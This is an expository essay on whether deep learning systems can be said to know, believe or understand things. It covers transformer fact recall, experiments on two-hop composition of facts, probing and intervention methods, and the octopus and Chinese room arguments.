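# Knowledge, Belief and Understanding in Deep Learning Systems: What Can Fairly Be Attributed

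## What is being asked when we ask whether a network knows something

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires its abilities by adjusting a large set of numbers to fit examples, instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Chatbots, image recognition, machine translation and the prediction of protein shapes all use it. People describe these programs in words they otherwise use for each other. They say that a chatbot knows the capital of Peru, believes that a treaty dates from 1648, or understands organic chemistry. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether any such statement is literally true, partly because they disagree about the programs themselves and partly because they disagree about what "know", "believe" and "understand" mean.

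Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two contradictory reactions to these systems. One is to ask how they could succeed as they do without genuine understanding, and the other is to ask how they could fail as they do if they had any.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that it is correct.

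*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four closely related prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, gave the right answer on 97.8% of single attempts. When a family counted as solved only if the model succeeded on all four attempts at each of its four prompts, the score fell to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. The pattern of the errors is more interesting than the size of the drop, since some drop is inevitable with sixteen chances to fail. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family, which is odd if the model simply lacked the ability to count or to read a colour.

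People and models also find different things hard. The human raters did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and best on pictures (84%), while the models' scores ranged from 98% on the former to 83% on the latter. The human and model percentages come from different sets of prompts, and Kelly and colleagues wrote the tasks to trip up models, so only the order of the categories is comparable. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported a wider gap on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, all since superseded, scored 10.6%.

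Models' ability in mathematics was uneven too, at least last summer. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that if models were better than all people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. That argument is already weaker, because OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

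A silly mistake does not show that a person lacks the relevant knowledge. When Kelly and colleagues asked four raters to list the capital letters in a sentence, three left out or added a letter, but nobody would infer that those three do not know what a capital letter is. To tell which mistakes count against knowledge, we need some idea of what goes on inside the system and of what knowledge is.

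### How a deep learning system works

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns another. In Freeborn's example, a network that sorts pictures into cats and non-cats receives a 28 × 28 image as a list of 784 pixel values and returns a probability for each label. In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. In symbols, layer $j$ computes

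$$x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j),$$

where $x_{j-1}$ is the list coming in, $W_j$ the table of weights, $b_j$ the constants and $\sigma$ the fixed function. The numbers in $W_j$ and $b_j$ are the network's parameters, which people often loosely call its weights. They are the same for every picture. The lists $x_j$ are its activations, and they exist only while the network processes one particular input. Whatever a network retains from training therefore sits in its parameters, and whatever it computes about the picture at hand sits in its activations.

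Training usually starts from random parameters. The program runs the network on a batch of examples, uses a formula to measure the error in the outputs, and uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce that error. It then makes those changes and goes on to the next batch. For a large network, it repeats these steps many thousands of times, without anyone entering a definition of a cat.

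A language model is a network trained in this way on text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The error on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that followed in the text. The error is 1.61 if $p$ was 0.2 and 0.11 if $p$ was 0.9. To write a reply, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

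Developers usually then train the model on sample conversations and on human judgements of its answers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) points out that this training changes the same parameters that hold the model's information and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core, as is commonly thought. The parameters then stay fixed, so a model does not learn from its chats in the way it learned from its training text.

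Predicting the next token is a shallow exercise for some texts, but for others it can require solving a problem. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, invented a language of 17 symbols whose sentences record solutions to the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. Each sentence gives the starting position and then the moves, so a network that keeps predicting the right next symbol for freshly scrambled positions is solving the puzzle. The training objective does not specify whether the network does so by a general method or by matching positions to stored ones.

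Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one list of activations for each position in the text and updates these lists in a long series of blocks, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. In simplified form, it adds to the list at position $i$ the mixture

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the list at position $j$, $V$ is a table of parameters, and the shares $a_{ij}$, which the network computes afresh for each text, add up to one. In "Nina filled the kettle because she wanted tea", attention can carry information about Nina to the position of "she". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron, is a small layered network of the kind described above. It transforms the list at one position with no access to the rest. Between them these parts may deliver an answer that training stored ready-made, or compose one from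 pieces stored separately, and a good deal of the argument about understanding turns on which it is.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers with access to a model can read every parameter and activation, but these numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines a working assumption in this research, that networks encode properties of their input as features. A widespread hypothesis is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. For example, a list of a thousand activations can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where moving the point in one direction might correspond to the text being more positive in tone, or to its being in French.

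In the French case, researchers could look for such a feature by running a thousand English and a thousand French sentences through a model, recording the activations at one layer, and training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about the language of the text. This does not show that the model uses that information. A passer-by can tell from a warm bonnet that someone has just driven a car, though the bonnet's warmth does not make the car move. A probe may likewise pick up a by-product that no later layer uses.

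An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers could take the average difference between the French and English activations and add it to the model's activations while it processes an English sentence. If the model continues in French, the added direction caused the change. They could also remove the direction and see whether the model starts mixing up the two languages while its grammar stays intact. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, which finds only a correlation, because it tests what causes the output. It can also mislead, since a large enough change to the activations may put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce. A specific change that the researchers predicted in advance is therefore stronger evidence than just any change in the output.

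Freeborn's further reservation about probes is that investigators train these classifiers afterwards, so they are not part of the system being studied. A probe can provide evidence that the system contains certain information, but the system's ability to derive answers from that information has to show up in what the system does when it runs.

### The word, the evidence and the system

Even a complete set of such experiments might not settle the argument. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares models' outputs with what one would expect if a single underlying state of belief produced them. Early models fit that description poorly, but highly capable ones behave coherently enough for it to predict them well, at least in one-off decision problems. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The disagreement would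 then be over what the word "belief" requires, which is a separate question from whether a system meets the requirement and from which system the claim is about.

To believe something is to take it to be true, in a way that affects what one says, infers and does. Philosophers dispute whether belief consists in that pattern of conduct or in an inner state that produces it. Knowledge also requires that the belief be true and that the person got it right by something better than luck. Understanding is usually of a subject, an event or a mechanism, while belief and knowledge often concern a single statement. Someone who understands a thing grasps how its parts depend on one another, well enough to cope with cases they have not met before. These definitions are rough starting points, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds no universally agreed, rigorous definition of understanding.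 The overlap between these concepts goes back to ancient Greek, in which *episteme* can mean knowledge, understanding or acquaintance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemology (the study of knowledge).

People often believe things they don't know, and know things they don't understand. Most medieval astronomers believed that the Sun circles the Earth, which they could not have known because it is false. A pupil can know that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 and have no idea what it was about. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because several independent programs have checked the proof, but Torres observes that those checks do not explain the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a working guide that already runs to 265 pages and still rests the main step on thirteen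 hypotheses it does not prove outright. Understanding also comes in degrees. Freeborn contrasts Tycho Brahe, who could predict where Mars would be by interpolating from careful observations, with Johannes Kepler, who could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. So evidence that a network knows many facts about a subject is not yet evidence that it understands the subject.

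People who seem to disagree about a network may partly disagree about what the word "knowledge" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that enable useful predictions, but not with the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Mariel Goddu and colleagues reply that the models know nothing at all in the human sense and that talk of even partial knowledge is dangerous. Both sides accept that the models predict text well and lack something people have. Much of their disagreement is about whether "knowledge" is the right word for what the models do have.

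Other denials do make a claim about the machine. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Perc, 2025) claims that language models are walks on graphs of linguistic transitions, not systems that form beliefs or models of the world. The first half of this claim describes the output, and the second half does not follow from it. One could also describe a person's typing as a chain of probable transitions. Williams and colleagues make the general point that many different procedures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The way to find out whether a network contains a model of anything is to look inside it, with the help of interventions and carefully designed behavioural tests.

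The answer also depends on what "it" refers to when we ask whether it knows something. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that sentences about what "the AI" believes assume the verb applies to a single thing, when a model, a search tool, a database and several other components may jointly produce the conversation. For example, a user mentions to a chatbot that her sister lives in Oslo, and ten minutes later it recommends a restaurant there. The parameters have not changed, and the same model has no information about the sister in anyone else's conversation. If anything here knows where she lives, it is the instance, meaning the trained model together with this one conversation. Lin distinguishes three places where such information may be held: the parameters, the current text, and outside stores such as user profiles, from which a product copies material into the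 text.

Our conclusions about ability can also depend on which system we test. Lin cites an older comparison in which a language model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools, so their figures measure the models alone, and we can infer little from them about the products built around those models.

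Philosophers have proposed several answers to the question of what holds any beliefs a system has. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the model itself, the hardware running it at a given moment, and the model as it takes part in a single conversation, and finds that the literature leans towards the last. Freeborn, who writes about understanding, often locates it in the whole deployed pipeline. This includes the routines that turn the world into input and the output into a claim, provided that they run automatically and are not added afterwards to make the system look good. Different answers may suit different purposes. It is natural to attribute knowledge of Peru to the model if it gives the same fact in every conversation, but not knowledge of a user's sister in Oslo that comes up in only one.

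### What a network knows and what people can learn from it

A different question is often described in the same terms. Beisbart's "Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, October 2026) surveys work on AI as an object of knowledge and as a tool for gaining knowledge of other things, and leaves open whether AI might also become a knower itself. Much of the entry concerns whether people are justified in basing beliefs on an AI system's output, and what would justify them.

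Whether people can learn something from a network is a separate question from whether the network knows it. A botanist can learn from tree rings that a summer three centuries ago was dry, although the tree knows nothing about it. Conversely, a network might contain a good model of some process in a form that no scientist can yet read. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. That record seems to justify biologists in believing its next prediction, or at least in treating it as an excellent approximation. Beisbart also suggests, with a "perhaps", that AlphaFold 2 can provide an understanding of protein folding, or even that it possesses one. Biologists can rely on the predictions without settling whether the network itself understands protein folding. Settling that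 would require saying what such understanding involves and then examining how the network arrives at its structures.

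## How networks recall stored facts and how they combine them

A language model that completes "Nairobi is the capital of" with "Kenya" has almost certainly been trained on that statement many times. The same model may complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Nairobi is the" with "Kenyan shilling". It could reach this answer in two ways. Its parameters may link the whole description to the shilling, or they may link Nairobi to Kenya and Kenya to the shilling, in which case the network has to join the two links while it processes the prompt.

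A network recalls an answer when it retrieves an association stored in its parameters. It composes an answer when it combines separately stored parts, while processing the input, to produce an answer that the parameters do not store. A fact can be written as $r(e) = e'$, where $r$ is a relation such as "the country whose capital is". A two-hop question asks for $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, and the unnamed middle item, $e_2 = r_1(e_1)$, is the bridge entity, here Kenya. The network composes its answer if it forms a representation of $e_2$ and uses it to reach $e_3 = r_2(e_2)$. It recalls the answer if its parameters lead from the description to $e_3$ without involving $e_2$. Each hop of a composed answer is normally itself a recall, and a network can use both routes at once.

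Memorisation and generalisation describe what training produced, judged over many inputs, rather than how a model produces a particular answer. A model that can name Kenya's capital when the question is worded in ways absent from its training data has generalised across wordings, but it still recalls the fact each time. A good score on new questions is therefore not by itself evidence of composition. A model can also compose an answer from two facts it memorised separately.

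### How a transformer recalls a fact

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together experiments that locate most factual recall in the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that work on one position at a time. When the prompt is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of", attention in the early layers brings information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge". Perceptrons in later layers then add stored information about the bridge at that position, including facts not needed to complete the prompt. Meanwhile, attention passes information about the relation, being in a city, to the final position, where the network predicts the next token. Attention at the final position then extracts the attribute that fits the relation, and the last layers turn it into a high probability for "San". Attention also retrieves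 some facts itself while moving information between positions.

A small example shows how a table of numbers can hold a fact. A perceptron applies two tables of weights in turn and sets negative results to zero in between. Let $g$ and $b$ be the strengths of the "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" features in the input, and suppose that one unit of the perceptron computes

$$h = \max(0,\; 2g + 2b - 3).$$

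If both features have strength 1, then $h = 1$. If only one is present, as with the Brooklyn Bridge or Golden Gate Park, the sum is negative and $h = 0$. The second table multiplies $h$ by a fixed list of numbers, which in Beckmann and Queloz's illustration amounts to

$$0.9\,d_{\text{San Francisco}} + 1.0\,d_{\text{opened in 1937}} + 0.8\,d_{\text{designed by Joseph Strauss}},$$

where each $d$ is a direction in the space of activations. The network adds this sum to the list of activations it already had for that position. If the prompt asks for a city, attention can pass on the component along the San Francisco direction and shrink the other two. If it asks for the designer, attention can pass on the component for Strauss.

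These numbers are all invented, and real features seldom line up with single units. But the same arithmetic works for real features, because a table of weights can turn any direction into a combination of others, and can do this for many directions at once. It can also subtract, so a perceptron might lower the "Los Angeles" feature when the input mentions the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year 1900 might likewise suppress the link to San Francisco, since the bridge did not exist then, but they know of no test of this.

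A link of this kind works only one way. The weights that turn the bridge's direction into the 1937 direction have no particular effect when the input is about 1937. This may help to explain the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned from "Ada's mother is Ruth" to name Ada's mother often cannot name Ruth's child, although the sentence answers both questions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that earlier researchers had found the curse in models trained on ordinary text, in models trained on synthetic text and in models that acquired the facts through later training. These models stored a path from a cue to an answer, which is less than most people mean when they say that somebody has learned a fact.

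### What happens when researchers edit a fact

If a table of weights holds the link between the bridge and San Francisco, one should be able to change the link by changing the table. Several editing methods do this. They treat the direction for the subject as a key, $k$, and whatever the table $W$ returns for it as a value, $Wk$. To replace that value with a new one, $v^*$, the simplest change is

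$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $v^*$ exactly. For any other key $q$ at right angles to $k$, $k^\top q$ is zero, so $W'q = Wq$ and the edit doesn't change the facts about $q$'s subject. To change the bridge's stored location to Seattle, we would choose a $v^*$ with the Seattle direction in place of the San Francisco one. Keys in a real network overlap, so practical methods have to limit how much an edit alters other facts.

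If the edited model now puts the bridge in Seattle, that shows the table can control the answer, but not that it held the fact before the edit. Every block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough addition from one block can outweigh a "San Francisco" contribution that still arrives from another. It would be better evidence of where the fact was stored if deleting the old link left the model unable to answer, though the deletion might only have broken a path that carries the fact from elsewhere.

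Editing can also show whether other answers depend on the edited fact. If a model works out the bridge's state from its city, changing the stored city to Seattle should also change the model's answer for the state to Washington. If the model has a separate link from the bridge to California, that link will survive the edit. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which edits to single facts failed to spread to the facts that follow from them. This would be expected if those facts had their own links, but it could also happen if the edit produced a value that the network can output but can't use for a further step.

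### The capital of the state containing Dallas

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to change the middle step while the network runs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Because single units in such a model tend to respond to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's perceptrons. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the act of naming a capital. The researchers then calculated which features activated which others on this prompt, and grouped the related ones.

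In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to make "Austin" a more likely output. The researchers also found a shortcut to the answer alongside this two-step route.

The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. In the most informative test, they ran a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated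 the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The later layers must have retrieved the capital of whatever state the activations represented. A stored link from the description to Austin cannot explain the answer Sacramento, since nothing in the text about Dallas leads to it. Some substitutions required a stronger intervention, particularly when the researchers inserted a place that was not a US state, so this mechanism may be partly specialised for states.

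The experiment shows that a language model can compose an answer internally, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The shortcut and the two-step route also lead to the same word on the unaltered prompt, so the correct answer alone would not have shown that Texas was involved.

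### Testing two-hop questions in bulk

Yang and colleagues had looked for the same two steps a year earlier, in LLaMA-2 models that are now long out of date. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they converted the activations at the end of the song's title into next-token probabilities, as if the network ended there. They used these to score how strongly the activations pointed to "Stevie". In about 70% of cases, the score was higher than when the prompt described somebody else, such as the singer of "Thriller".

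For the second hop, they altered the activations to raise the score and found that the model's completions came closer to those it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. For up to 23% of question types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. These percentages measure how often the changes went in the predicted direction, not how often the model answered correctly, and the route they detect may not be the one that determined the output.

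Counting correct answers would not have solved the problem, because a shortcut can produce them too. The full question and its answer may have appeared together in training text, or part of the question may be enough to produce the answer. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country where Akira Kurosawa was born could answer "yen" because Japanese names and "yen" often appear together in its training text, without representing Japan as the country of birth. Balesni and colleagues report that later work found memorised answers could account for most, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions answered without written steps.

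Balesni and colleagues removed such shortcuts by inventing 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts, each worded in thirty ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the procedure. They then tested the models on the remaining 243 chains. The models recalled the single facts and mostly got the two-hop questions right when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately.

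The researchers tried to fix this. A network processes its layers in order, so it cannot use Hay to look up the birthplace if it has already passed the layers that store the birthplace. If this were the only difficulty, the network should still answer about half of the questions, because the facts would happen to be in the right order. To rule it out, the researchers trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy did not improve. Rewarding the network during training for representing the bridge entity at the right point did not help either.

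Putting the two facts in the same training document did help, but this isn't clear evidence of composition, because Russ and Showing then occur together and the model can learn a direct link between them. Models also did better with both facts in the prompt, where attention can reach them at once.

The clearest success came from mixing invented and real facts. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for instance, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for a fact about her favourite language, such as its creator. No training text could have linked her to the answer. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of those facts and about 65% of the real ones, and got about 20% of the two-hop questions right without writing anything first. If it had combined the two facts every time it could recall both, it would have scored about $0.99 \times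 0.65 \approx 64\%$, so it combined them in roughly a third of the cases its recall allowed.

### Why two known facts may fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from the bridge entity's two roles. In training, Hay is the output of one fact and the input of another. An activation that helps the model output "Hay" may be poorly suited to looking up where Hay was born.

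Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar result in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data stated each fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples. After long training, the network perfectly answered new questions that combined two facts from those examples. Later it also began to answer questions in which only the second fact had appeared in a two-hop example. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

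By the fifth layer, the network's activations already identified the bridge entity. The researchers replaced these activations with ones taken from a different fact that ends in the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, but later it usually didn't, and the change coincided with the rise in two-hop accuracy. So the network had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, and the first hop was working.

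The second hop failed because it required the upper layers to look up a fact, which they had never had to do for the unpractised facts. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this conversion almost exactly with a single table of weights. Training the upper layers on the same single facts, supplied as activations instead of symbols, substantially improved the results. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves, so that the activations passed through the same layers twice, made the network succeed on all types of question.

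This would also explain why the real facts about Scala helped. Ordinary text often refers to well-known things indirectly, so a model's original training may have given it practice in using facts about Scala when the name does not appear. The model had no such practice with facts about Hay beyond the one chain.

Reusing layers only partly solves the problem. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that controlled studies usually train networks to predict only the answers, while real language models learn to predict every token. When they trained on every token, both standard and looped transformers answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. They then designed a looped network that feeds the bridge entity into the second pass as an ordinary input token. Two of its three variants were almost perfect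 when trained on answers alone. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the network could still recall both facts.

Training at a larger scale brought only modest success in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of general text. Each test prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for a birth year given in the prompt, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. When asked for the birth year of one of the other three people, most models stayed near 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models did not have to retrieve any of these facts from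 their parameters, so part of the difficulty lies in chaining facts together.

### Facts written into a memory module

Some recent models include a large lookup table next to their ordinary layers. A fixed rule converts input tokens into addresses, and the network reads the rows at those addresses. Developers can add a fact by changing a few rows and remove it by restoring them. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked in *Atoms, Not Knowledge* whether a model can combine facts added this way.

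Gao and colleagues wrote 50 chains of two invented facts into a small model with 124 million parameters, and repeated the experiment three times. In one run the model answered 13 of the 50 two-hop questions, which require both facts in a chain. When the prompt supplied the bridge entity that links the two facts, the model answered 27. Its two-hop score was no higher than its recall of the separate facts would predict, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the module stores separate "atoms" which the model can retrieve but does not combine.

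The figures do not quite support this. In that run the model could recall 22 of the 50 first facts and 28 of the 50 second facts. If recalling one were independent of recalling the other, it could recall both for about $50 \times 0.44 \times 0.56 \approx 12.3$ chains. A model that always combined the facts correctly when it could recall both would score about 12, and this one scored 13. Supplying the bridge entity removes the need for the first fact, so the score should rise to about 28, and it rose to 27. Failures to recall the first fact may explain the whole gap.

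A better reason for doubt is that, in a control, prompts that paired a relation with the wrong subject still produced the written answer in 10 of 50 cases. Many of the 13 successes may therefore have been accidental. It would be more informative to know how many of those successes came from chains where the model could recall both facts.

Gao and colleagues also tried six chains in a production model with 177 billion parameters, and even supplying the bridge entity did not help. But when they asked the model directly for the second fact in each chain, it did not produce any of them, so it was already failing at recall before it had to combine facts.

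### A direction that separates reasoning from memory tasks

These experiments examine one question or one chain at a time. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general difference in activations between reasoning and recall. They gave four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters two kinds of questions: those that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and those that call for memory, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions to get a direction $r$ pointing from memory towards reasoning.

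In all four families, this direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in both English and Chinese. The more reasoning a question needed, as rated by GPT-4o, the further its activations lay along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

Adding a multiple of $r$ to the activations raised accuracy on the reasoning part of one standard test from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma 2 9B, though only from 20.8% to 21.7% in Mistral 7B. Shifting the activations the other way helped with memory questions. The direction therefore has some influence on how well the model does, as well as being readable by a probe.

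It does not, however, show whether a given answer came from recall or composition. Hong and colleagues sorted the questions by whether they seem to require recall or reasoning, but a model can answer a reasoning question from memory. This probably happened in their own experiments. When they suppressed the direction, accuracy fell less on a well-known set of school arithmetic problems than on new variants with different numbers, which suggests that the models had seen some of the originals in training. They also define memorisation as failing to generalise to altered questions, so they use "memory" for both a property of the trained model and a way of producing a particular answer. Finding out whether an answer went through a bridge entity still requires intervening on that entity.

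### Newer models and written steps

Models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. On a set of questions that chain ordinary facts, for example by asking which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60%. A meaningless count to 300 placed after the question helped Gemini by giving the network more positions to compute in. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer some four- and five-hop questions without written steps. It runs its activations through the same layers more than once, which may help for the reason Zhang and colleagues found, though its general improvement over earlier models could also be responsible.

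Ward, Gould and Woodruff found broader evidence for this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 succeeded half of the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. This task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the plausible range for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. Some of the tasks test factual recall, so the trend does not only reflect how well models combine facts. Still, it makes the chance-level results of 2024 a poor guide to what current models can do.

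Even so, models can usually do more when they write out a chain of thought. Asked where Russ's spouse was born, a model can first write that Russ is married to Hay. "Hay", the bridge entity, is now part of the text, so it enters the network at the first layer, in the same form as in the sentences from which the model learned Hay's birthplace. All the layers are available again, and the second hop is ordinary recall. This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues trained, which had learned both facts, could fail completely when asked to name the city directly, but mostly succeed when they wrote out the steps.

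Writing out the intermediate steps also makes them easier to learn. Training on a worked answer corrects each step separately, while training on the final answer alone gives the same correction whether the model combined facts to reach it or memorised it. Writing the steps out also means that the number of steps no longer depends on how many layers the network has.

Composition in writing still fits the definition above, because the model stores the parts but not the answer. Written composition uses several runs of the network and the text between them, whereas internal composition uses the activations in a single run. A model can also do both. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two hops in each written step could reason twice as deep, in a chain of the same length, as one that takes a single hop per step.

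However, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A model may reach "Austin" by a shortcut and write "Texas" first because explanations usually include such a step. A version of the Dallas experiment can test this without access to the activations. A researcher changes "Texas" to "California" in the written chain, lets the model continue, and checks whether it still answers "Austin".

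## Whether a network's internal states are about anything

In the Dallas experiment, the researchers labelled some of the model's features "Texas" and others "California". The labels are convenient, but they are accurate only if numbers inside a language model can be about a place, which many philosophers dispute. The same doubt applies to belief, because a belief that Paris is in France has to be about Paris, and is true or false depending on where Paris is. Philosophers use "content" for what a state is about and "representation" for a state that has content. If none of a network's states has content, the network has no beliefs, however accurate its answers.

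### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning the words as mere marks or sounds, cannot learn what they mean. The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. *Climbing towards NLU* defines it as the relation between a form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the form to get across.
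2. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contain forms and nothing else.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.

To support the third premise, Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting their messages that it can pass for one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and wants to discuss it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus could no longer pass for the other islander, because it cannot connect the word "catapult" to anything.

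A chatbot that talks sensibly about an unfamiliar catapult would not refute them, since they hold that learning meaning from form is impossible in principle. The premises are easier to attack. The second is no longer true of many models, which developers also train on images. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the argument fragile because, even if it succeeds, it applies only to text-only systems. They reply to the third premise that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists inferred microscopic causes from what they could see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses of this kind.

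The argument is also about the meaning of words, which is not quite the same as the content of internal states. Someone who knows no French can read a French sentence aloud. We might doubt that they mean anything by it, but they still have plenty of beliefs.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) reached a broader conclusion forty years earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching some symbols with others by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program cannot understand Chinese "solely on that basis" either, because a computer, as a computer, has nothing that the man in the room lacks (quoted in the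 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room).

*Can a Machine Think?* (1997) lists the premises that Searle later gave: programs are entirely defined by their formal structure, or syntax; minds have contents, or semantics; and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. They imply that no program is sufficient by itself to produce a mind. Searle adds that brains cause minds, so he accepts that physical things can think and denies only that running a program is what makes them think.

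The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle found it hard to see how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could believe this, in a passage reprinted in an exchange in The New York Review of Books. He also argued that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

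This isn't decisive, because people don't understand everything that goes on inside them. Part of the visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, and most people could not say how large those differences are. Likewise, the memorised program might have states about restaurants in Beijing without the man knowing it.

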